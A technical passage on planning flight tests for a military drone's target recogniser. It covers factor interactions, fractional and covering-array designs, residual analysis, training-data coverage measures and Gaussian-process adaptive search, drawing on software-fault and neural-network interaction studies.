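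In experimental design this property is called heredity. It does not mean that main effects are larger than interactions, which would be effect hierarchy. The winter recogniser scores 100% on the measure of Butler and colleagues, because its average and all seven of its effects are on the list. Heredity therefore does not ensure that a small test will detect a three-factor failure. The two networks behind the 80% figure were a small text classifier and a network that matches images with captions, so the evidence is also narrower than the phrase "language models" suggests. Butler and colleagues also found that explanations with interactions reproduced the networks' outputs about 15 to 25% more faithfully than explanations with main effects alone.

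Training seems to affect how complicated the interactions become. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the interactions that carry over from training data to new data mostly involve few inputs. When training continues for too long and the network starts to fit accidental patterns in its training data, it gains interactions among a moderate number of inputs that do not carry over. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when finished language models were trained further on new examples. Complicated interactions disappeared early, often within the first 1,000 steps, and later training gradually added new ones that other models did not share. A tester can ask the contractor whether accuracy on new images lagged behind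 accuracy on the training images, the usual sign of overlong training.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University produced all of this work except *ProxySPEX*, so the studies do not confirm one another independently.

### Why patches don't stand in for weather and terrain

These results don't carry over to flight tests, mainly because the factors are different. Blanking a patch removes information from one place in one image, whereas snow changes the background in every patch, brightens the underside of the vehicle and weakens the contrast along its edges. The eight winter conditions produce eight different images, and none of them is a partly blanked version of another, so a list of the interactions within one image contains no information about what happens when the whole scene changes.

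Weather and terrain can also interact before the image reaches the network. Netting is easy to see against snow at noon, but in low sun, long shadows may break up its outline. Netting, snow and low sun together could hide a vehicle that would be visible with any two of them. Even a network that only added up the evidence from each patch of the image would then show a three-factor interaction.

The same would be true of a network whose score falls by equal steps, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers analyse the network's confidence, and the factors' effects on confidence can combine simply even when their effects on the labels do not.

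Each list of interactions also applies to only one input. Zhang, Ren and Lou found considerable overlap between inputs of the same kind. The 100 most common interactions accounted for 83% of the sizeable ones in photographs of people wearing glasses, and for 69% in three-dimensional scans of motorbikes. But they had marked the same parts, such as the nose or the front wheel, in every example. There is no comparable set of matching parts for a tank on bare ground at noon and a tank under netting in snow.

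Complicated interactions among image patches may still average out over thousands of frames, leaving a detection rate that depends on the weather in a simple way. The patch studies are therefore poor evidence either way on whether a few factors and simple interactions explain the results, and the tester has to examine the scene conditions themselves.

### What the software-fault studies found

Other researchers have counted how many conditions must occur together before ordinary software fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analyses 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and compares them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) breaks down the NASA figures in more detail.

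| Software | Failures from one condition | From one or two | From up to three | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 67% | 93% | 98% | 6 or fewer |
| Recalled medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser and server | about 40% (server) | more than 70% | almost 90% (server) | 6 or fewer |

Some well-known accidents took only one condition to cause. A zero in a database field disabled the US Navy cruiser *Yorktown* because the software divided by it and the ship's network crashed.

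Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warned that testing all pairs of conditions may miss 10 to 40% of faults, or more, which is too many for critical software. According to *Combinatorial Software Testing* in LogiGear Magazine, testing all pairs can reveal anywhere from 50 to 97% of faults. NASA's Remote Agent, which planned operations aboard a spacecraft without human help, was one of the harder cases. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of certain faults in its planning software but only about half of the faults in its engine and interfaces.

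Kuhn's early summary of the evidence, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST is more confident now. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states the rule as "all or nearly all failures involve only 1 to 6 factors" and recommends tests that cover every combination of four to six factors where strong assurance matters.

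If the rule held for neural networks, the winter recogniser's failure would be one of the less common kind, and failures that need seven conditions would almost never occur. Some researchers apply these methods to learned models. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports that measuring which combinations a data set covers can help testers choose images that are difficult for a network that reads handwritten digits, and can help developers choose training data. These results support covering combinations to pick tests for a simple task, but they don't show how many conditions each failure needs.

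The first reason to doubt that the counts carry over to neural networks is their probable cause. A training course from SBA Research (2019), a research centre in Vienna, compared software failures with 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, where a program does one thing or another depending on some condition. The number of variables at each decision point followed roughly the same pattern as the number of conditions behind each failure. Programmers mostly write decisions that depend on one or two variables, so one or two variables are enough to trigger most faults. But no programmer writes a recogniser's decisions. Common networks do contain simple switches, such as max(0, x), but each switch depends on a weighted sum of many inputs.

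Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo noted another limitation. Testing all combinations of a few values works when variables have only a few values. For a continuous variable such as distance, testers have to divide the range into classes and assume that if the software works for one value in a class, it works for the others. That assumption can fail for a brittle network. They also thought the method might be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as a control network's does.

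Software faults are also usually repeatable. If the faulty branch runs, the program fails, so one test of the right combination reveals the fault. The winter recogniser, however, still finds 10% of vehicles in its worst conditions, and a less severe failure might lower the rate from 90% to 60%. One short pass could easily miss such a drop.

Finally, the percentages cover only failures that somebody noticed and reported in enough detail to count the conditions. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 met that standard. Failures that need many conditions are rarer and harder to explain, so they are more likely to be missing. This matters more for military neural networks than for ordinary software, because opponents have a reason to search for unusual combinations of conditions.

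### Flying the test in stages

This evidence suggests how to test the drone's recogniser, though it doesn't establish how the recogniser behaves. Interactions among two or three conditions are plausible enough that the tester should plan for them, but simple patterns are common enough that starting with a full factorial would usually waste flights. It makes sense to fly a small design first and keep part of the budget for following up on the results.

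Testing starts with stored video and simulation because they cost less than flights. A tester can apply every combination of several digital changes to stored frames, as Arif and colleagues did. To save computing time, they ran each combination in batches of 100 inputs and stopped once the last few batches gave nearly the same accuracy. With a simulator, the tester can run all 128 combinations of the drone's seven factors and list the largest effects of every order. The real recogniser may behave differently, but the tester can use the list to choose which interactions the flights should separate from other effects.

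For the flights, the tester should choose a 16-run plan that includes the worst case. Operators can often guess which level of each factor is harder for the recogniser. If the tester marks the harder level as + for every factor, the plan described earlier has one flight with all seven factors at +. A failure that needs any combination of harder levels, from two to all seven, should show up on that flight. This assumes that the operators guess correctly and that adding a difficulty doesn't make the recogniser succeed where it would otherwise fail. In the winter test, the same rule would lead the tester to choose the odd half, which contains the failure.

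### Reading the residuals

A residual is the difference between a run's result and the fitted equation's estimate for that run. Suppose the tester flies all eight winter runs and fits two equations, one with main effects only and one that adds the two-factor interactions.

| Hard conditions present | True rate | Estimate, main effects only | Estimate with two-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
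| None | 90% | 110% | 80% |
| One | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Two | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Three | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The first equation overestimates performance in the worst condition by 40 points and gives an impossible 110% in the best. The second is within 10 points everywhere, but its residuals alternate between +10 and −10 as hard conditions accumulate because it omits the three-factor interaction. When flights vary by 10 points, a tester would easily see the first equation's errors but would hardly notice the pattern in the second's.

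A four-run half leaves no residuals to read, because, like the eight-run plan for seven factors, it has as many coefficients as runs.

Other patterns deserve attention as well.

| What the tester sees | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Several effects of nearly the same size, including interactions | One bad combination of conditions | List the settings that the worst flights share |
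| No clear group of small effects | Many active effects, or more nuisance variation than expected | Repeat some flights to measure the nuisance variation |
| Estimates above 100% or below zero | A missing interaction, or a response that needs transforming | Fit the equation to the scores, or to a transformed rate |
| One flight far from its estimate | A rare combination, or an accident on that flight | Repeat the flight before explaining it |
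| A large interaction between factors that have no main effects | Another interaction in the same column | Fly extra runs to separate them |

### Adding runs to separate aliased effects

In the eight-run drone test, the recogniser failed on partly hidden vehicles in scrub, and the tester wrongly blamed dusk. The standard remedy is to fly eight more runs with every sign reversed, so that noon replaces dusk, scrub replaces bare ground, and so on. In the new set, the two flights over partly hidden vehicles in scrub take place at noon, so dusk seems to raise the detection rate by 20 points, whereas in the first set it seemed to lower it by 20. Averaged over all 16 flights, the estimated effect of dusk is zero, which is correct. Reversing all the signs separates every main effect from the two-factor interactions in any eight-run design of this kind.

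Reversing all the signs doesn't help with the 16-run plan. Each of its aliasing rules involves an even number of factors, so the reversal produces the same 16 combinations. Reversing just one factor, such as light, produces 16 new combinations, and together the 32 flights separate light and all its two-factor interactions from the other main effects and two-factor interactions. But another 16 flights may use up the budget, and a few well-chosen ones are usually enough.

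Suppose a recogniser's detection rate falls from 90% to 10% only when the vehicle is partly hidden in scrub at dusk. The 16-run plan includes two flights in those conditions, and both fail. The analysis correctly shows effects of −20 points for light, background and obscuration, and for three groups of two-factor interactions. It also shows an effect of −20 points for aspect angle, which has no influence on this recogniser, because the plan uses the same column for aspect angle and the three-factor interaction of light, background and obscuration.

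The two failed flights are more informative than the effects. They differ in range, depression angle and vehicle type, so the failure probably does not depend on those factors. Both had the side view, dusk, scrub and partial hiding. In the 16-run plan, any flight with three of these four conditions also has the fourth. The cause could therefore be all four conditions or any three of them, and the results fit these five explanations equally well. Four more flights, each with one of the four conditions changed to its easier level, can separate the explanations.

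| Extra flight | Aspect | Light | Background | Obscuration | A failure here means the cause is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | **front** | dusk | scrub | partly hidden | dusk, scrub and hiding |
| 18 | side | **noon** | scrub | partly hidden | side view, scrub and hiding |
| 19 | side | dusk | **bare ground** | partly hidden | side view, dusk and hiding |
| 20 | side | dusk | scrub | **in the open** | side view, dusk and scrub |

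If none of the four flights fails, the recogniser fails only when all four conditions are present. For this recogniser, flight 17 fails and the other three succeed. One flight of each kind is enough to detect an 80-point drop, because the usual variation is only 10 points. Detecting a 20-point drop would take several of each.

Extra flights usually take place on a later day, with a different crew or in different weather. The tester should therefore repeat one failed flight and one successful flight along with them. If the repeats don't match the originals, the new flights can't be compared directly with the old ones.

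### Confirming predictions at untested combinations

The tester now has an explanation, but the plan and the extra flights cover only 20 of the 128 combinations. The last step is to predict the results for some of the other 108 and then fly them. The tester should write down the predictions before flying, because a surprising result is easy to explain afterwards.

No prediction will be exact. If the equation has five coefficients and the tester fitted it to 16 balanced flights that vary by 10 points, the prediction for one new flight has a standard error of

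10 × √(1 + 5/16) ≈ 11.5 points

So if the tester estimated the variation from the same 16 flights, a result more than about 25 points from its prediction is a warning.

Some of these flights should be at the combinations where an error in the equation would do the most harm. In the even half of the winter test, a single flight in low sun, over snow, against a netted vehicle would have exposed the mistake. The rest should be at combinations drawn at random, so that the zero-failure bound applies. If ten random flights all match their predictions, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 26% of the untested combinations would fail to match theirs. With 20 flights the figure is about 14%. These bounds give only modest assurance, and the equation's own margins of error will look much tighter.

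A single surprise may come from one bad combination, which the tester can identify with a few more flights, as before. If several of the ten are surprises and share no conditions, a short equation is unlikely to describe the recogniser. The remaining flights are then better used to cover as many combinations as possible than to estimate effects.

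## Choosing test conditions when there are too many combinations to run

The drone test has only 128 combinations because each of its seven factors has two levels. Two levels are too coarse for a recogniser that soldiers will use on vehicles facing in any direction. Shaya's radar networks lost much of their accuracy when the depression angle was 15° from the nearest angle in the training data. There are many more combinations if the tester gives each factor the levels that operators ask for and adds four factors that the first plan left out.

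| Factor | Levels | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slant range | 4 | 4 |
| Depression angle | 3 | 12 |
| Aspect angle | 8 | 96 |
| Light | 3 | 288 |
| Background | 5 | 1,440 |
| Obscuration | 3 | 4,320 |
| Vehicle type | 6 | 25,920 |
| Weather | 4 | 103,680 |
| Sensor setting | 3 | 311,040 |
| Vehicle moving or still | 2 | 622,080 |
| Decoys or none | 2 | 1,244,160 |

At ten passes a day, every day of the year, it would take about seven years to cover every combination of the first seven factors, and about 340 years to cover all eleven. A simulator that needed one second per combination would cover all eleven in two weeks, but the tester could check only a tiny share of its results with real flights. The tester therefore has to leave out most combinations, and every way of choosing which ones depends on an assumption about the recogniser or about how soldiers will use it.

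### Where the factors come from

Most factors come from the mission. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a procedure for testing obstacle detectors on driverless trains that would also suit the drone. Operators and engineers list everything that can appear in a scene, such as track, signals, weather and vehicles on crossing roads. They then divide each item's properties, such as the curvature of the track, into a few ranges. For the drone, the list would start with the vehicle, the ground under it, the light and the drone's position.

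The engineers who built the sensor can add factors that operators rarely think about, such as zoom, exposure and video compression.

The training data are another source of factors. Images usually come with metadata, which are labels that record things like the time, place and camera. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, use metadata as a stand-in for the features a network has learned, because nobody can list those features directly. One example is a set of satellite images of aircraft, labeled by image resolution, hour of day, season, type of landscape and camera angle. A label that hardly varies in the training data is a strong candidate for a factor. For example, if every training image shows a desert in summer, the tester should include other landscapes and seasons.

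The tester also has to decide how finely to divide each factor. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of car brake software, where a tester might let one speed stand for the whole range from 30 to 80 km/h. A neural network's results vary even within a narrow range, so they require only that the probability of failure be about the same throughout each range. They concede that testers can hardly work out such ranges systematically. Sweeps and closely spaced pairs of runs can at least show which ranges need splitting.

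Finally, some combinations are impossible. In Lanus and colleagues' framework for satellite networks, testers list these as constraints so that no run uses them. If one of the drone's three sensor settings doesn't work at night, which is one of the three kinds of light, that rules out a ninth of the combinations but still leaves 1,105,920.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A network may also respond to something that no operator or engineer has mentioned and no label records. In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor that was almost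 directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time and was 90% confident in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so their effects were aliased and testers could not tell which change hurt performance. Most testers would have listed the sensor and the angle as factors, but fewer would have thought of the number of missiles, because a person who can recognise one missile can usually recognise three. The network's high confidence also matters, because the crew could not have told from its scores that conditions had become unfamiliar.

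Networks can also rely on the background. A network trained to tell huskies from wolves may learn to detect snow if only the wolves in its pictures stand in snow. A military recogniser could similarly learn the pattern of one army's camouflage paint, or the wheel ruts at the range where the contractor took its pictures. The visible background may be just part of the problem, though, because blanking it out recovered only a little of the accuracy that Shaya's radar networks lost on new scenes.

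Testers can't list such cues in advance, but they can vary them. Suppose one vehicle in ten has some feature, such as fresh paint, that makes the recogniser fail. If the tester borrows three vehicles and flies over them 60 times, there is a 73% chance that none of the three has the feature, in which case none of the 60 flights will reveal the problem. If every flight used a different vehicle, the chance would be about 0.2%. Few programmes can borrow 60 vehicles, but a tester can usually change the vehicles, the parking spots and the site several times during a test.

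With stored images, the tester can check more directly: blank out or replace the background, or change the vehicle's colour, and see whether the label changes. When flights fail, the tester should look for things they have in common apart from the listed factors. This is much easier if the crew has recorded details such as the site and the individual vehicle.

### Dropping and merging factors

The tester can shorten the list by running a screening experiment. A small two-level design, perhaps in simulation or on stored video, shows which factors have large effects. The tester then drops the factors that appear to have no effect and merges levels that give the same results.

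Testers can also merge conditions based on what they know about the vehicles. If a vehicle looks much the same from the left and right, five of the eight aspect angles are enough, which cuts the 25,920 combinations to 16,200. But many tanks carry tools or fuel drums on one side only, and in low sun one side is in shadow.

Screening relies on the assumption that a factor with no visible effect in a small experiment has none elsewhere. That assumption is false for the winter recogniser, which fails only when three conditions coincide. A tester who relied on the four flights that showed no effects would have dropped all three factors. It is safer to let a dropped factor vary uncontrolled from flight to flight. If it matters after all, the results will scatter more than expected.

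Lanus and Freeman describe a more thorough method. For each combination of two conditions, researchers remove the training images that contain it, train a network from scratch on the same number of images, and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. In the satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the network found). Season affected only recall, and camera angle affected neither.

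A tester should not conclude that angle is generally unimportant, since it made a very large difference to Shaya's radar networks. Using the method to study every pair of levels in the drone's first seven factors would also mean training 428 networks, one for each pair, and only the contractor could do that.

### Narrowing the permitted conditions of use

An army can also shorten the list by forbidding some uses. Engineers who work on driverless vehicles call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. Commanders might allow crews to use the drone's recogniser only at the two shorter ranges, at noon or dusk, and never over towns. If towns are one of the five backgrounds, these limits reduce the combinations of the first seven factors from 25,920 to 6,912.

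The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI favour such limits because, as Lanus and Freeman note, they require systems to have "explicit, well-defined uses". Lanus and Freeman also point out that people choose AI over ordinary software largely because it can adapt to conditions that nobody encountered before deployment. A strict limit gives up some of that advantage.

Setting limits on use assumes that crews will know when they are outside them and will stop using the system. Crews can control range, depression angle and time of day, but not aspect angle, obscuration or vehicle type. The enemy chooses those three, and crews would have to find the vehicle before they could apply a limit on them. A crew under threat may also use the recogniser at a forbidden range because it has nothing better. The tester should therefore fly a few passes just outside the limits to see how quickly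 performance falls.

A monitor could in principle warn the crew when a situation is unfamiliar. Lanus and Freeman suggest that a system might detect this by comparing its current conditions with those in its training data, but they leave the monitor's design to future work.

### Covering every pair or triple of levels

A covering array keeps all the factors and levels but omits most of their combinations. The tester first chooses its *strength*, which is the number of factors in each combination the array must cover. At strength two, every pair of levels from different factors appears in at least one flight, and at strength three, every triple does.

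The drone's array needs at least 48 flights at strength two, because each flight shows one aspect angle and one vehicle type, and there are 8 × 6 = 48 such pairs. The tester can start with those 48 flights and then assign a background to each, as in this table.

| Aspect | Tank | Personnel carrier | Howitzer | Truck | Missile launcher | Radar vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | bare | scrub | wood | road | town | bare |
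| Front right | scrub | wood | road | town | bare | scrub |
| Right | wood | road | town | bare | scrub | wood |
| Rear right | road | town | bare | scrub | wood | road |
| Rear | town | bare | scrub | wood | road | town |
| Rear left | bare | scrub | wood | road | town | bare |
| Left | scrub | wood | road | town | bare | scrub |
| Front left | wood | road | town | bare | scrub | wood |

Each cell is one flight. Every row and every column contains all five backgrounds, so each background appears with every aspect and every vehicle type. The tester then has to add range, depression angle, light and obscuration in the same way, so that every value of each also appears with every value of the others. Software searches for an array that does this in as close to 48 flights as possible, though the finished array may need a few more.

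At strength three, the three factors with the most levels set the minimum, which is 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 flights. The 48 flights in the table cover 48 of those 240 combinations, or 20%. At strength four, the minimum is 960 flights.

The four extra factors do not raise these minimums. Weather has four levels, so it forms at most 8 × 4 = 32 pairs with any other factor and at most 8 × 6 × 4 = 192 triples with any two others. Every flight has some weather and some sensor setting, so a tester who chooses these carefully covers more pairs with the same flights. The array may grow a little, while the number of possible combinations grows 48-fold. Lanus and Freeman note that for a fixed strength and number of levels, an array's size increases only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

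Removing levels reduces the minimum number of runs more than removing factors does. If the tester merges the eight aspects into five, that minimum falls from 48 to 30 for pairs and from 240 to 150 for triples.

Choosing flights at random would be less efficient for this purpose. On average, 48 random flights would miss about 17 of the 48 pairs of aspect angle and vehicle type.

Using a covering array assumes that a failure needs no more conditions than the array's strength, and that those conditions are among the listed factors and levels. The studies of software faults support the first assumption for ordinary programs, but their results may not carry over to neural networks.

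### What one flight per combination can't show

A covering array guarantees that each combination occurs in the test, but a combination that sometimes causes failures may not cause one during the test. If the recogniser misses 40% of tanks seen from the front, a single flight testing that view has a 60% chance of showing no failure.

One flight also gives a poor estimate of a detection rate. If rates vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 10 points, a flight that scores 85% is consistent with an average from about 65% to 100%. If the tester records only success or failure, the tester can conclude from one success, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 95%. Estimating a failure rate to within 10 points can take almost 100 flights, so doing this for all 48 pairs of aspect and vehicle type could take more than 4,600.

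Factors with few levels get more repeats. Light and obscuration have only nine pairs of levels, so each pair appears about five times in 48 flights. Each vehicle type appears eight times. The tester can take rough averages over these repeats, although the other factors change between them and add to the scatter.

An array also does not identify the cause of a failure. With eleven factors, each flight contains 55 pairs of levels and 165 triples, and any of them might be responsible. If the responsible combination causes a failure every time, the tester can rule out those that also appear in successful flights. A few extra flights can then separate the remaining explanations, as in the test of partly hidden vehicles in scrub at dusk. Mathematicians have also designed *locating arrays*, which build this separation into the original plan. Lanus and Freeman knew of no one who had used such methods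 to find the cause of a failure in an AI system.

### Sampling conditions by expected use

A covering array tests rare conditions at least as often as common ones, so the share of its flights that succeed is a poor estimate of average performance in the field. Wiesbrock gives the example of a network that correctly labels 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

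Wiesbrock and Großmann looked for the same effect in experiments. They tested an object detector on sets of images that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of image attributes, and none reproduced the accuracy its developers had reported. They also tested a network that recognises pedestrian attributes, such as age, and has a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Its accuracy was clearly different on test sets that gave all combinations equal weight. Sets that matched how often each attribute occurred came much closer to the reported figure, and the closest sets also matched how often attributes occurred together.

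These experiments show that the mix of test conditions matters, but they don't show that the reported accuracy was right. For the pedestrian network, Wiesbrock and Großmann drew the test images from the training data, so a good match meant only that the two sets had a similar mix of conditions. A recogniser trained on an unrealistic mix would have passed the same check.

Wiesbrock's 2026 paper explains how to build the expected mix for a complicated environment. The tester divides each factor into levels, as before, and estimates how often each level occurs. For the drone's first seven factors, this takes 32 percentages, instead of one for each of the 25,920 combinations. The tester then describes how the factors depend on each other. In the railway example, high-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections than urban ones. For the drone, snow would make some kinds of light and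 some backgrounds more likely. An algorithm combines the estimates and dependencies into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and draws test conditions from it. If a flight calls for a range between 1 and 2 km, the tester picks the exact distance at random from that interval.

The number of flights then depends on the precision the tester wants, not on the number of combinations. Suppose a recogniser must fail on fewer than 10% of passes and actually fails on 5%. By Wiesbrock's formula, the tester needs about 290 flights to have a 5% chance of rejecting this recogniser and a 5% chance of accepting one that fails on 10%. Wiesbrock and Großmann worked through a stricter case where the developer claims a failure rate of 5% and the tester wants to check it to within half a percentage point. Even with a 20% chance of each kind of mistake, this took 9,326 tests.

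A tester can save some flights by putting more of them where the results are less predictable. Suppose that 80% of missions take place over open ground, where the recogniser fails 2% of the time, and 20% over scrub, where it fails 30% of the time. With 60 flights, the usual rule for dividing them puts 27 over scrub, instead of the 12 that would match its share of missions. After weighting the two groups by their share of missions, the overall failure rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points instead of 3.1. To do this, the tester needs rough failure rates before the test, perhaps from simulation.

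Wiesbrock also proposes using expected frequencies to reweight old results. A tester could fly a covering array to look for failures, then weight each flight by how common its conditions are. This can be inefficient. Suppose an array has eight flights for each of six vehicle types, but three-quarters of the vehicles in the field are trucks and the rest are evenly divided among the other types. The weighted average of all 48 flights is then only about as precise as an average of 14 random flights. Reweighting also can't make up for a common condition that the test omitted.

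All of this assumes that the tester knows how often each condition will occur. A railway can get much of that information from its own records, but an army knows less about where its opponent will hide, as Sparrow and colleagues argued in 2018. The opponent may also change its habits when it learns what the recogniser misses. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real mix of conditions is better than none. That is reasonable for average performance, as long as the tester recalculates the average for several plausible mixes.

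A system's overall accuracy depends on how often each condition appears in the test. Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in images, was right about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Military Times, which cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Human analysts were right 84% of the time. If Maven had scored 70% in good conditions and 30% in bad ones, an overall figure of 60% would mean that a quarter of the images came from bad conditions. A unit that worked in bad conditions half the time would see 50% accuracy.

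An average can also hide poor performance on one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that must miss no more than one person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows but almost never misses light-skinned people, so it meets the requirement on average. He recommends testing each group separately against the limit. The drone's tester should do the same for any vehicle type that would be especially dangerous to miss.

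Wiesbrock thinks that combinatorial tests are not valid for AI unless they account for how often conditions occur, because every network makes some mistakes and a single failure proves little. This is a good objection to using a covering array to measure accuracy. It is weaker when the tester wants to know whether an enemy could exploit a combination, since a failure that recurs whenever tanks stand in scrub matters even if tanks rarely do so now. Wiesbrock's paper is a single-author technical report, with the comparison to conventional test methods left to future work.

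### Finding combinations that are missing from the training data

Covering arrays also suggest measuring which combinations of inputs the training data contain, to help decide which conditions need the most testing. For a neural network, this makes more sense than showing that tests exercise the conditions and decisions in the code, as developers of life-critical aviation software have to do. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing all of the code reveals little about how a network responds to rare inputs. It also notes that accidents often involve several conditions at once, and mentions a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

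Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), a team from Virginia Tech and NIST, proposed a measure for comparing two sets of data in this way. It is simplest for pairs of conditions:

share of new pairs = (pairs in the field that are absent from training) / (all pairs in the field)

The result is 0 if the training data include every pair that occurs in the field, and 1 if they include none. Suppose the contractor for the winter recogniser has four kinds of training image.

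| Ground | Netting | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | No | High |
| Bare | No | Low |
| Bare | Yes | High |
| Snow | No | High |

Each of the six conditions appears in the training data. Three factors with two levels each give 12 possible pairs, and the training images contain nine of them. The missing pairs are snow with netting, snow with low sun, and netting with low sun. If the drone encounters all eight combinations in the field, the share of pairs that are new is 3/12, or 0.25. If it flies only over netted vehicles on snow in low sun, all three pairs it encounters are new, so the share is 1. A contractor could truthfully say that the training data include snow, netting and low sun, even though no training image combines any two of them.

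Lanus and Freeman summarise several tests of the idea. A network trained to recognise aircraft in images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a network trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. This fits the measure, because the northern images contained a larger share of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs, a difference of 10%. In another study, researchers retrained a network after adding a small number of images from the new location. Accuracy was higher when they chose images that contained missing combinations than when they chose the same number at random.

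*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* reports a similar result for handwritten digits. The network was more accurate on test images whose combinations all appeared in its training data than on images with new ones. These findings give a tester good reason to focus on missing combinations, but they come from a few civilian data sets. A comparison between two parts of California can't show how large a gap has to be before performance suffers.

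The measure also ignores how often a combination occurs. One image of a netted vehicle on snow counts as much as 10,000 such images, although a network will learn far more from the larger set. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) recognised this limitation in earlier measures and proposed a new method in a draft that NIST was still developing in January 2025. Lanus and Freeman also report preliminary work on frequencies. In a separate draft, NIST (2021) described its measures of the differences between data sets as research tools and left the question of which are useful for assurance to later work.

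The measure also can't detect gaps in unlabeled factors. If nobody recorded the vehicles' paint, it can't show that the training data lack freshly painted tanks. Lanus and Freeman add that the results can be misleading if testers include factors that don't affect the network or leave out ones that do. A gap in an irrelevant factor would lead testers to fly tests in conditions that don't need attention.

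The tester also needs access to the training data, which the government may have to buy. Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, set out to study whether this access is worth the cost. They hypothesize that testers need fewer samples if they have the model, and fewer still if they also have its training data. They built a small trial system with two drones and a network that detects vehicles, but left testing the hypothesis to future work.

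If the contractor shares only the metadata, the tester can still list the missing pairs and choose flights that include them. One flight can include several missing pairs, so a few flights may be enough to try each of them once. Flights that fail or nearly fail are good starting points for an adaptive search, in which each result helps the tester choose the next condition.

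## Searching for failures between the planned test points

In *adaptive search*, each result helps to decide the next condition to test. The February 2025 guidebook recommends this kind of sequential red-teaming for finding worst cases. It takes far more runs than a flight programme can carry out, so testers do most of it in simulation and repeat only a few chosen conditions with the real system. The steps for the drone are as follows.

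1. Choose the factors, their ranges and a score that a computer can calculate for every run, such as the detection rate on a simulated pass.
2. Run a first set of conditions spread evenly over the ranges.
3. Fit a surrogate model to the results and use it to predict the score in untested conditions.
4. Choose the next condition where the model predicts a failure, or where its prediction is uncertain.
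5. Run it, refit the model and return to step 4, until the search meets a stopping rule that the tester set in advance.
6. Fly a few of the conditions that the search picked out.

Step 4 requires a compromise, because a tester who only tries conditions close to a known failure will keep finding the same failure, and one who only tries the most uncertain conditions will end up spreading the tests evenly.

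### What the surrogate model calculates

Suppose a simulator can show the recogniser a vehicle at any aspect angle from 0° (front) to 90° (side), and averages enough passes at each angle to make nuisance variation negligible. The recogniser finds 90% of vehicles at every angle except between 40° and 50°, where it finds 20%. The tester's first runs, at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, all give 90%.

The most common surrogate model for this purpose is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the unknown rates as numbers that vary around some average, and assumes that rates at nearby angles are closely correlated. A typical formula for the correlation between two angles d degrees apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The *length scale* ℓ determines how quickly the correlation fades. If ℓ is 15°, the correlation is 0.61 for angles 15° apart, 0.14 for 30° and 0.01 for 45°. The prediction at a new angle is

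prediction = m + w₁(y₁ − m) + w₂(y₂ − m) + …

where m is the average that the tester assumes beforehand, the y's are the results so far and the w's are weights that the computer calculates from the correlations. At 45°, the runs at 30° and 60° each have a weight of 0.54, and the two distant runs each have a weight of −0.06. If m is 90%, the prediction is also 90%, because no result differs from m. The model also calculates how uncertain the prediction is:

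uncertainty = s × √(1 − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

Here s is the standard deviation the tester assumes for the rates before any runs, and each c is the correlation between the new angle and a tested one. If s is 20 points, the uncertainty is zero at the four tested angles and about 12 points at 45°. It is nearly as large at 15° and 75°, so a search that picks the most uncertain angles will test all three next. The run at 45° gives a rate of 20%, so the tester finds the failure by the seventh run.

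The next runs depend on the rule for choosing conditions. If the tester always runs the angle with the lowest predicted rate, the search will stay right beside 45° and reveal little. If the tester instead looks for angles where the prediction is both steep and uncertain, the next two runs will be at about 37° and 53°, and both will give 90%. Two more runs, about halfway between 45° and each of these, will show that the failure extends from about 40° to 50°. The search takes 11 runs in total, whereas even spacing would take 25 to locate the edges as precisely.

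### A tool that looks for steep changes

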